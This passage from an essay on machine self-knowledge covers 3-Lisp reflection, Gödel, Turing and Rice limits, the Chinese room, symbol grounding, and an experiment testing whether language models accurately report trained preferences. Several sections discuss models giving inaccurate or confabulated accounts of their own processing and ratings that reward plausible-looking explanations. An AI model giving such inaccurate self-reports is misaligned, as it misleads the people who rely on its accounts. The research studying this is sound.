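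The drawback is that this one representation must be both easy to reason about and efficient to run, and those aims often conflict. Maes describes an alternative in which the self-representation consists of statements about the system, for example that it must finish within a certain time. The interpreter then has to find a way to make those statements true. In 1987 it was still unclear how far anyone could build such systems.

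### An infinite tower on a finite machine

A reflective procedure is a program too, so something has to run it. In 3-Lisp, another copy of the same interpreter runs it, one level up. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, the interpreter that runs that interpreter is at level 2, and the tower continues forever. When the user's program calls `inspect`, the procedure runs at level 1. If `inspect` calls a reflective procedure of its own, that one runs at level 2 and can examine `inspect` partway through its execution.

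This arrangement avoids the regress that affected the log because no level has to contain a description of its own current activity. Level 0 is paused while `inspect` examines it, and `inspect` has its own environment and continuation at level 1, so it doesn't disturb what it describes. A programmer who wants a description of the inspection can get one from level 2.

A real computer can't run infinitely many interpreters, but it doesn't need to, because until a program calls a reflective procedure, every level above it predictably runs the standard interpreter. Smith also designed the interpreter not to build up records of its own as it works through a program. All the state it needs is in the environment and continuation it passes along.

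A practical implementation can therefore run the user's program directly. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the state that level 1 would have been in if it had been running all along, and moves up to that level. When the procedure returns control, the implementation moves down again. The whole implementation is about 50 lines long.

A programmer who knows how many levels a program will need can use a simpler method, a fixed stack of interpreters with an ordinary one at the top. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, a draft by Smith and Jim des Rivières, who worked with him on 3-Lisp, shows this arrangement. It also discusses restarting a computation after the implementation runs into a problem. If the implementation has recorded all the program's interactions with the outside world, it can replay the run up to that point without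 repeating those interactions. Such a record is also a compact log, because one can reconstruct every step from the program's text and its inputs, including steps that nobody thought to record.

In 1984 Smith had not yet worked out a mathematical account of what 3-Lisp programs mean, and the infinite tower could still look like a circular definition. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) described the tower without using reflection.

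### What the description leaves out

3-Lisp shows that a symbolic program can hold a correct account of its own processing and act on it, but only at the level of detail its designer chose. If a user types `(+ 36 59)`, a reflective procedure can inspect the expression, the environment and the continuation, but it can't detect whether the machine carried a 1. Addition is built into 3-Lisp, so the level 1 interpreter handles a plus sign by adding, the level 2 interpreter carries out that addition by adding too, and the same happens at every higher level.

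Smith's word for this is "absorbed". A description absorbs a feature if it explains the feature by using it, as when a logic textbook explains that "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true. The designer can decide what to absorb. If someone rewrote addition as a 3-Lisp procedure that works column by column, `inspect` could report the carry, but the simpler built-in operations used by that procedure would be absorbed instead.

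The description also leaves out the hardware. Smith ran 3-Lisp on a PDP-10, a large computer of the period, and remarked that the PDP-10 "is not itself reflective." As an account of the computer's own steps, the description would be false, because the PDP-10 never ran an infinite tower of interpreters, only a short program that gave the same results. The description is true of the 3-Lisp program, just as "I carried the 1" can be true of a decimal adding routine on a binary machine.

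Its accuracy therefore depends on the implementation behaving exactly as the tower would, and implementations can have bugs. In the acknowledgments to *Computational Reflections*, Smith credits des Rivières with finding and fixing one in the 3-Lisp code printed in the dissertation.

The description also leaves out the program's purpose. A reflective procedure can find that the program is about to add 10, but not that the 10 is a delivery charge, unless somebody has put that fact into the program. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN's rules, and Smith found it in 3-Lisp. Smith had a working version within weeks of deciding to build it in early 1981. He then spent the rest of the year explaining in plain English why he had designed it that way, which he estimated took about ten times as much work. The code did not contain the theory of meaning behind the design, so a 3-Lisp program could not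 have recovered it through reflection.

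## What can no system prove or predict about itself?

A program can't always correctly announce its own next output, even if it can inspect what it is doing and what it still has to do, as a 3-Lisp program can. Suppose a user asks such a program to announce whether its next output will be "yes" or "no", but its programmer has made it read the announcement and then print the opposite. Whichever answer it announces will be false, and a faster computer or a more detailed self-description would not help.

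*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to an equation. Let the prediction P and the action A each be 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A. Suppose the acting system learns P before it acts and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. The prediction would then have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution. The argument doesn't depend on free will, because the acting system could be either a stubborn person or a circuit that inverts its input.

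The action can still be fully determined. If the predictor finds no solution and prints 0 by default, the action will be 1. Anyone who knows the setup can work this out in advance, and so can the predictor, but if it printed 1, the action would be 0. A bystander could write down "1" and keep it hidden. The program could also store a correct prediction if its programmer gave it a place for predictions that its acting part never reads.

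Most systems do not do the opposite of what they predict, and a program that always did what it had predicted would always be right. The argument therefore rules out a method of self-prediction that works for every system, but a particular system may predict itself very well.

### Questions about programs in general

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a similar result about programs. Some programs never stop, for instance because they get stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to write one program, H, that takes any program and its input and correctly determines whether that program would eventually stop.

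Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any given program will stop. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we could write a program D that obtains its own text and runs H on it. D then loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

This rules out a general method, but a particular program can still be right about itself. For example, a program that prints "I will stop" and then stops has made a correct prediction. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no further input has 2^1000 possible states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, a second machine could run this test, but it would need more memory than the first and would take far too long to be practical.

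In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. It covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Correctly adding every pair of numbers is one example. Suppose a program R could always tell whether a program adds correctly. We could then write a program P that runs R on P's own text. If R outputs "yes", P prints 0 whatever the numbers are. Otherwise, P adds them correctly. R's output is wrong in both cases, so R cannot exist.

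Rice's theorem implies that no self-checking routine can work in every program and always report correctly whether that program does its job. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print", or to whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, which one can find out by running it for that many steps.

### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

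A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A system's proof of its own consistency would therefore be reassuring.

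Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it meets three conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the system must be consistent and contain a modest amount of arithmetic, and a machine must be able to recognize its axioms. Gödel's theorems do not apply to some weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

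Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a system F that can express statements about numbers could also express statements about its own proofs. He then used a method much like the one behind a quine to construct a statement G that F proves to be equivalent to "F has no proof of G."

Suppose F proved G. F could check that proof, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. F can carry out this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

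So if a system of this kind proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Even without this result, such a proof would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. A consistent system of this kind also cannot prove that any particular statement, even 0 = 1, is unprovable in it. A system that cannot prove some statement is consistent, so proving that a statement is unprovable would amount to proving its own consistency.

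The theorem also requires the system to express consistency in the standard way. The logician J. Barkley Rosser defined a kind of provability in which a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code number. A system can prove that it has no such proof of 0 = 1, because it has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and can check that no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code number.

A less ambitious goal is for a system to prove, one statement at a time, that if it can prove A, then A is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system can prove this only for statements it can already prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unless Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, it cannot prove that the conjecture would be true if Peano arithmetic proved it.

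Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Adding "not A" to F as an axiom gives a consistent system, because it could cause a contradiction only if F proved A. The enlarged system can deduce from "not A" that F does not prove A. This is equivalent to saying that the enlarged system is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

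A system also cannot state in a single sentence that everything it proves is true. That sentence would need a formula "True" that applies to statements of the system's own language, and the system would have to prove, for each statement A, that True(A) holds if and only if A does. Alfred Tarski proved that such a formula would make the system contradict itself, because we could use it to construct a statement L that the system proves to be equivalent to "L is not true".

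A richer language can define truth for all the statements of a poorer one. A system can also define truth for some limited classes of its own statements, such as sums (36 + 59 = 95). If its self-reports all have a simple form such as "I used Rule 3", Tarski's theorem does not prevent it from defining truth for them.

### Predictors and observers inside the world

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine could not fully predict its own future even if the laws of physics determined everything. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments assume a limited predictor, which cannot describe its own describing or hold enough information about itself. Similar limits prevent a program from logging all its own logging.

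Popper's remaining argument used Gödel's theorem to suggest that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has by then. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a better predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) notes that Popper also thought no one inside the world could completely predict the growth of knowledge.

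Donald MacKay, a physicist who moved into brain research, made a different argument in 1960. He assumed that a person's brain works deterministically and that a change in what she believes changes her brain. Suppose a scientist calculates a complete description of her brain at the moment of a coming choice. If she believes the description, her brain changes and the description is no longer accurate. The scientist could adjust it to allow for her believing it, but then it would be accurate only if she believed it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that she could reject any such description without being mistaken.

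His argument works best for a complete description of the brain. A simpler prediction, such as that she will order soup, could be right whether or not she believes it. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) also rejects the general claim that predictions can't allow for their own effects, because control theory already deals with such cases.

Takács goes much further, concluding from the paradox of prediction that determinism contradicts itself and that an omniscient predictor could not exist even as an abstraction. Neither claim follows, because when the predictor prints 0 by default, the action is still determined, and an observer outside the system can predict it if they don't tell the system their prediction.

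Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that an observer also cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not events are partly random. It depends on the observer being only part of the system, so that the whole system can be in different states while the observer's state is the same. A program with only 400 bits to describe a 1,000-bit memory has the same limit, but it may still be able to distinguish all the states that matter for a particular question, such as whether it carried a 1.

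Wolpert treats prediction, observation and memory together. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question to be answered, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, there is a setup with which it correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

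No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?" If it answers "yes", its conclusion is "yes", so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", its conclusion is "no", so the correct answer was "yes". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) compares such proofs to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

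The proof holds even if the device has unlimited computing power and its input includes the correct answer. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* notes that the device can also be a person, or a group of people with any equipment. Wolpert also shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. So adding a second system and having the two check each other doesn't remove the limit.

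The definition does not mention time, so it also covers memory, and Wolpert concludes that no general-purpose recording device is infallible. But such a device has to fail only on certain questions. In a deterministic universe, one of them is "An hour ago, was the universe in a state that would lead you to answer no to this question?" The question is about the past, but the right answer depends on the answer the device gives. That is not normally true of questions about past processing, such as "Did you carry a 1?" Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it.

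### What remains possible

A program cannot change a finished run by reporting on it. Even a program that always does the opposite of what it announces can record each action and print the record afterward. Someone else can check the record by rerunning the program on the same inputs. A finished run also shows that the program halts on those inputs, though no program can predict this for every program.

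Formal systems can likewise report on proofs they have completed. A machine can always check whether a given list of statements is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a system with enough arithmetic proves A, it can also prove that it has a proof of A. The difficulty is with claims about everything the system will ever prove, or about what it will never prove. MYCIN's report that it had used a certain rule was about one finished consultation, and a language model's explanation of how it has just added 36 and 59 is about one finished calculation. These theorems don't imply that either report must be wrong.

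People can also verify many particular programs for all possible inputs. One example is a program that adds two numbers column by column from the right. After any number of columns, the digits it has written plus the value of the carry equal the sum of the parts it has processed. For 36 + 59, it has written 5 after one column and carries a 1 worth 10, which makes 15, or 6 + 9. Each new column preserves this relation, so it still holds when no columns are left. The program must reach that point because each step leaves one column fewer. It therefore always stops with the right answer. Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that would settle such questions for every program.

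A stronger system can also prove that a weaker one is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers and that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. Simply adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom would not persuade anyone who doubted it. Gentzen's proof gives a reason to believe it, though a skeptic can still question the induction he used. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency either.

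### Do human minds escape these limits?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by fixed operations, so it corresponds to a formal system. That system has a Gödel statement G, which the machine cannot prove. A human can see that G is true, so the human mind is not that machine. Adding G as an axiom would create a new machine with a new Gödel statement, and Lucas could repeat the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and also argued that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

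The main objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that it is consistent. If he is a machine of this kind, he would have to know that his own reasoning is consistent, which the second theorem says he cannot prove from within. Even experts can misjudge whether a system is consistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system of his, and Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

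Lucas replied that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people correct when they notice them. An inconsistent machine would accept any statement, and people don't. He also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. These are good reasons to doubt that a human being is simply an inconsistent formal system, but they don't establish that human reasoning is consistent. A contradiction could stay hidden for a long time, and our consistency could be false even if we have to assume it. Lucas also pointed to Gentzen's proof, but Gentzen could use principles from outside Peano arithmetic, and it is unclear how people could use principles from outside all of their own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that arguments like Lucas's fail.

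In 1951 Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems did not rule out the second. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that he might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. The machine's rules might be so complicated that no person could construct its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. But even with a full specification of the machine and its Gödel statement, Lucas would still need to know that the machine was consistent.

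## Do a system's words about itself refer to its own states?

Gödel's statement G is about proofs only because Gödel chose a code in which certain numbers stand for proofs. Someone who didn't know the code would see a long statement about whole numbers. A self-report in ordinary words also depends on an interpretation. When a program prints "I carried the 1", the readers' interpretation may be all that connects those words to the program's processing.

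### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could hold a perfect conversation without understanding any of it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions, and passes out other characters. The people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

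Critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

To extend the story to self-reports, suppose someone passes in the Chinese for "How did you think of that answer?" and the rulebook leads Searle to pass out the Chinese for "It reminded me of my childhood in Beijing." Searle knows how he produced the earlier answer and could describe it faithfully in English. The Chinese account is false, and he doesn't know he has given one. A different rulebook might have led him to write the Chinese for "I looked it up in a book." That would be true, but he would have written it only because the rulebook's author had included it.

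In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) compared the computer's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "horse", "with" and "stripes". The learner looks up "horse", finds more characters, and keeps looking up characters without ever learning what any of them stands for.

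Harnad thought that someone who already spoke another language could perhaps learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, though with difficulty. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in much this way, helped by their own languages and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. He thought it impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he compared a purely symbolic model of the mind to a learner in that position. He added in a footnote that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help. Developers later trained language models on roughly that much text.

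The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have meanings that belong to the system itself and aren't, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

### Icons, categories and names

Harnad's proposed solution begins with two human abilities. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and they can recognize both as horses, not donkeys.

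He suggested that a person compares horses by using iconic representations. These are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. The mind can lay one copy over another and register how well they match.

Icons alone are not enough to recognize a horse, because there are too many of them and the icons of horses blend into those of donkeys. The mind has to keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things it might confuse them with. Harnad called the result a categorical representation. A few of these may be inborn, but people must learn most of them from experience. He suggested that a neural network could learn them by receiving icons with the right names and adjusting its weights until it named new icons correctly.

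The word "horse" can then name whatever this detector picks out. A learner who has grounded "stripes" in the same way can ground "zebra" from the dictionary alone, as a horse with stripes, and recognize the first one she sees. The dictionary becomes useful once she has learned enough words outside it. According to *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), a post on Harnad's blog, about 1,000 words might be enough to define all the others.

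Harnad didn't claim that an icon means anything, any more than the image in a camera does. A single label that a system produces whenever it sees a horse doesn't mean anything either. He proposed two tests for the complete system. It must be able to combine its symbols by rules into statements that have a systematic interpretation, and to discriminate, identify and describe the things those symbols refer to. If it passes both, its abilities fix the interpretation of its symbols, without help from an onlooker. Harnad conceded that even passing both tests would not guarantee subjective meaning.

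### Are words about oneself easier to ground?

A system needs eyes or a camera to detect horses, but a program can detect its own states by reading its memory directly. This suggests that a system's words about itself should be easier to ground than its words about anything else.

The explanations given by MYCIN, a medical program, contained both disease names and rule numbers. If somebody had replaced "meningitis" with "blorp" throughout the program, a stranger who examined only the program and its memory could not have discovered which disease a blorp was. But the stranger could have learned what "535" stood for by watching MYCIN find rule 535, run it, print it, and distinguish it from rule 543. In 3-Lisp, the connection between a description and the state it describes is even closer, because a program can change its own state by changing the description.

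Searle replies to such arguments that a causal connection is not meaning. He imagined himself in the Chinese room inside a robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the robot's camera and some of those he passes out move its arms. He still sees only characters, so he still understands nothing. The same reply would apply if the characters came from a sensor inside the robot's computer. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) draws a similar distinction. It describes Harnad's symbol grounding problem as one about physical reference, which is narrower than the general problem of how anything can be about anything.

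Even if Searle is right, a system can report its own states accurately without understanding the report. A car's fuel gauge doesn't understand fuel, but its reading is right or wrong because the manufacturer connected it to the tank and the driver knows how to read it. Harnad's recent view is consistent with this. In *Doing and Feeling*, another post on his blog, he remarks that mechanisms from burglar alarms to language models can detect and report their internal states, and he finds it remarkable how articulately language models do it. He still denies that this amounts to consciousness, since in his view a conscious state has to be felt.

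An internal state can cause a system's report and still be mislabeled in it. If a mechanic connected the gauge marked "fuel" to the oil tank, a driver who trusted it would run out of fuel. MYCIN's programmers could choose labels that matched its internal states, but nobody chose labels for a language model's states.

### Words learned from other people's descriptions

A language model learns words such as "think", "notice" and "carry" from texts in which people mostly describe people. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, asks what a model would report if it could not introspect. It would be unlikely to produce a statement that it had no access to its internal states, because such statements are probably rare in its training text, and more likely to produce the kind of self-report that people give.

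Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models' words can nevertheless refer to things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they restate Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of discrete symbols. They distinguish several senses of "grounding", including sensorimotor grounding, the link between a concept and what a system perceives and does, and referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents. They consider referential grounding the central problem, and argue that Harnad's solution doesn't solve it and that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

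On their account, reference depends on the right kind of causal history. A state of a system can refer to horses if it carries information about horses and if evolution, learning or training shaped it to do so. People who had seen horses wrote some of the texts a language model is trained on, so a causal chain runs from horses to the model. Developers often train models further on human ratings of their answers, which can favor states that help the model get facts about horses right. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a similar description of the chain, in which people's use of words to refer to things leaves patterns in language, and training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

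When a model describes itself, the chain leads back to people instead of the model's own states. For "I carried the 1", it leads to schoolchildren adding on paper. The training text contains no traces of this model's activations because people wrote it before the model existed, although recent models may have been trained on text about the activations of earlier ones. Human ratings don't necessarily help. Raters can't see the activations, so if they reward explanations of 36 + 59 that look right, they will reward the schoolbook explanation whatever method the model used.

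Developers could give better feedback if they knew what state the model was in, for example because they had induced that state themselves. They could then reward only the reports that matched it. This would give the model's words for its own states a history more like that of the word "horse".

Under the stricter condition Harnad sets in the 2025 post, language models would need to have learned enough categories directly, through sensorimotor trial and error, to support the rest of their vocabulary. Training on text alone doesn't provide this, or the nearest equivalent for self-reports, which would be to have the model name its own states and correct it whenever it was wrong.

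A more practical approach is to ask what each of a system's symbols correlates with, and under what conditions, rather than whether its symbols have meaning in general. Suppose a camera system displays the number of people in a room. In daylight the number is nearly always right, but in poor light it is unreliable because the system also counts mannequins. We can find out where it fails only by testing it. We could test "I carried the 1" in the same way, by checking over thousands of sums whether the phrase appears when a particular internal state does.

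A correlation between a phrase and a state can mislead in two ways. The two might correlate only because both depend on the question, as in the program that looked at the last digits and printed a line about carrying. Researchers might also give a state the wrong label. Suppose a network has one state for a large first number and another for a large second number. Both will be active mainly when the total is large, so a researcher could label the pair "large total". The pair's activity would predict a large total well, even though the network has no state for the total. To rule out such mistakes, researchers have to intervene in the system and see what changes.

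### Is there a proof that symbols cannot ground themselves?

Such tests would have little point if self-grounding were provably impossible. Liu (2025) claims to establish limits of this kind in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*. The argument has four stages and comes in a logical and an information-theoretic form.

The logical form of the argument begins with a purely symbolic system, which has symbols and rules but no link from the symbols to anything else. In its latest version, the impossibility of grounding follows directly from this definition. That is correct, but it doesn't establish which real systems fit the definition. A running 3-Lisp program doesn't fit it, because the program's symbols for its own variables depend on the state of those variables.

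The next stage gives the system a fixed, finite list of meanings. An argument like Gödel's shows that the system then can't consistently and completely define which truths it can ground. This result, like Tarski's theorem, limits a general theory of the system's own meanings, but simple reports such as "I used rule 535" don't need such a theory.

According to the next step in the argument, a system cannot deduce new meanings from its existing rules, so they must come from outside, and adding them amounts to physical contact with the world. Deduction alone cannot tell a program what a newly attached sensor measures, but every time a program reads an input, it receives information it couldn't have deduced. To report on itself, a program needs information about its own state, which a reflective program can read.

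The last step of the argument is that no fixed algorithm can acquire meanings in this way, so a system must interact with the world through a body. At most, this rules out a single algorithm that handles every possible case. A fixed algorithm can still learn a great deal from data. For example, the neural network in Harnad's own proposal would learn to recognize horses by using a fixed procedure to adjust its weights.

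The information-theoretic form defines grounding as compression. A possible world is a string of data, and a system grounds that world if it can reproduce the string from a shorter program. Most strings have no shorter program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Liu concludes that a purely symbolic system can ground almost no possible worlds.

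The counting is right, but those worlds are random noise, which people couldn't make sense of either. The definition is also doubtful, because an ordinary file-compression program can shrink a Chinese dictionary to a fraction of its size without knowing any more than Searle does about what the characters stand for.

Even if we accept the definition, a program's own processing is one of the easiest worlds to ground. Anyone can replay a run from the program's text and inputs, so a few lines of code can generate a log of a million entries. Neither form of the argument shows that a system's words about itself can't refer to its states.

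### Training a model on preferences it is never told

Experiments can test whether a particular model's reports are connected to its processing. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to have preferences that no text had described to them, then asked the models to describe those preferences.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing among options of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be choosing a washing machine. They described each option by five attributes, such as noise and price, and gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. They then trained the model to pick which of two options a character would prefer according to these weights, without showing it the weights. Because the weights were random, the model could not rely on common sense, such as by assuming that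 Gregor would prefer a quieter machine.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute when deciding for that character. The model couldn't look back at its earlier choices, and the researchers never trained it on this question. They calculated the weights that best accounted for its choices and measured how well these correlated with the weights it reported. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

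They used Qwen3, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to describe its new preferences accurately, and that ability came late. In a copy of this model saved early in training, the choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the choices at only about 0.25. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

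Atkinson and colleagues call the later copy faithful and the early one unfaithful. They use "faithful" to mean only that a copy's reports match its choices. They call a report grounded if the process it describes caused it, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. It is therefore clearer to call the two copies accurate and inaccurate, and to treat the cause of their reports as a separate question.

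To compare the copies, the researchers looked at where each one stored its preferences. Training had left the model's original weights unchanged and added a small set of new weights to each of its 64 layers. The researchers removed these added weights a few layers at a time. The removals that affected the accurate copy were five or six layers earlier than those that affected the inaccurate one. The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language processing, in later layers, to use it.

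They tested this idea on a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still chose well, and its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative. This is good evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled it directly. They don't know why the largest model's preferences moved to earlier layers without this restriction.

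### Testing for a shared cause

The researchers then tried to distinguish accurate from inaccurate models without reading the reports. They added a new character to each of the two saved copies, using the same training data for both, and repeated this to make 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the later copy, not the early one, reported accurately.

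One study estimated how much each newly added component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. If the same components were responsible for both, the two sets of estimates would be similar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no similarity, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and those with inaccurate reports averaged 0.08. The components that mattered most for reports were around layer 38 in both groups. Those that mattered most for choices were also around layer 38 in the accurate models, but around layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

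These estimates only approximate the effect of switching components on or off, so the researchers also tested this directly. They ranked the components by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

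The test doesn't yet work for individual models, because the accurate models' scores varied widely and some overlapped with those of the inaccurate models. The 32 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Every accurate model was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the early copy, so some other difference between the two copies might explain part of the result. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller analysis of the early copy alone, which described some characters' preferences much better than others. Characters with more accurate reports tended to have more similar estimates, but the correlation, which they call "a sign of life", was only about 0.2 and barely distinguishable from zero.

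### What a shared cause leaves open

If the same components drive a model's choices and its reports of its preferences, the model did not learn to report its preferences as a skill separate from choosing. Finding this out is real progress on the causal half of the question. The test does not require understanding the reports, so it would work as well if they were in an unknown language.

The reports could still be false, because a model could use the right information wrongly. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the reports correlated negatively with the choices. Because the preferences were random, reports unconnected to them should have shown an average correlation of about zero. Perhaps these models' preferences did influence their reports, but in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues don't explain the result. They also point out that a model with no shared components might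 be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

The reports also differ from MYCIN's account of a consultation. The researchers asked the model how it had weighted the attributes in its decision, but it had not made a decision in that conversation. An accurate answer therefore described how it tends to decide. Similarly, a traveler could be right about what she usually looks for in a hotel and still be wrong about why she chose the one she stayed in last night.

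None of this would change Searle's mind. Suppose his rulebook includes a card with five numbers for Gregor Samsa. Under the rules, he calculates the answer from the card when a question is about which machine Gregor would prefer, and copies out the numbers when it is about how much each attribute matters. The same numbers cause both the choices and the reports, and the reports are accurate, but Searle still doesn't know that they are about washing machines.

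Coelho Mollo and Millière's account doesn't clearly settle the matter either. Training shaped the model's preferences to guide its choices but never rewarded the model for describing them. Whether the reported numbers refer to those preferences depends on whether the training that shaped the choices can also determine what the numbers refer to.

The researchers asked how heavily "you" had weighted each attribute, but they also told the model to imagine being the character. The model may have learned that Gregor likes noisy machines and used that fact both to choose for him and to answer the question. Its report would then be about Gregor, and would be true of the model's own processing only because the model had used the same fact to choose. Researchers could test this by changing how the model chooses for Gregor without changing what it has learned about him, then checking whether its report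 matches the new choices or what it learned about him.

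## Is there processing that no symbolic description captures?

A model that has learned Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines can report it as five numbers, one for each attribute. Most of the processing inside a network or a brain has no such ready-made list, and some philosophers and engineers have claimed that part of it cannot be described symbolically. That claim can mean at least three things. It can mean that no symbolic description exists in any notation, that one exists but nobody can give it in concepts people already have, or that one could be given but would be too long to say or take in.

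It is easy to find evidence that a description would be very long and then conclude, wrongly, that there isn't one.

### Does a description exist at all?

For a neural network that runs on a digital computer, a complete symbolic description exists, because the computer needs one to run the network. It consists of the weights and the rule for calculating each activation from earlier ones. Suppose one unit adds the two digits in a column, subtracts 9.5, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. For 6 and 9, it gets 5.5 and outputs 1. That describes the unit completely, and what it detects has a name, a carry. Another unit might multiply the outputs of 4,000 others by weights such as 0.83 and −1.27 and add the results. Its description is just as complete and uses the same kinds of symbols, even if nobody has a name for what the unit detects.

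With enough paper and time, a person could follow a complete symbolic description of a digital network and get the same output as the computer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, remark that a network's calculation from input to output is as much a program of its behavior as one could hope for, yet researchers don't think having it amounts to understanding the network. Digital networks therefore have a complete symbolic description but lack one that helps people understand them.

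Brains and analog computers are harder cases, because their quantities seem to vary continuously. A voltage could have infinitely many digits that follow no pattern, in which case no finite string of symbols could state it exactly. But a short string of symbols can still state the law by which the voltage changes. Physicists write such laws as differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes.

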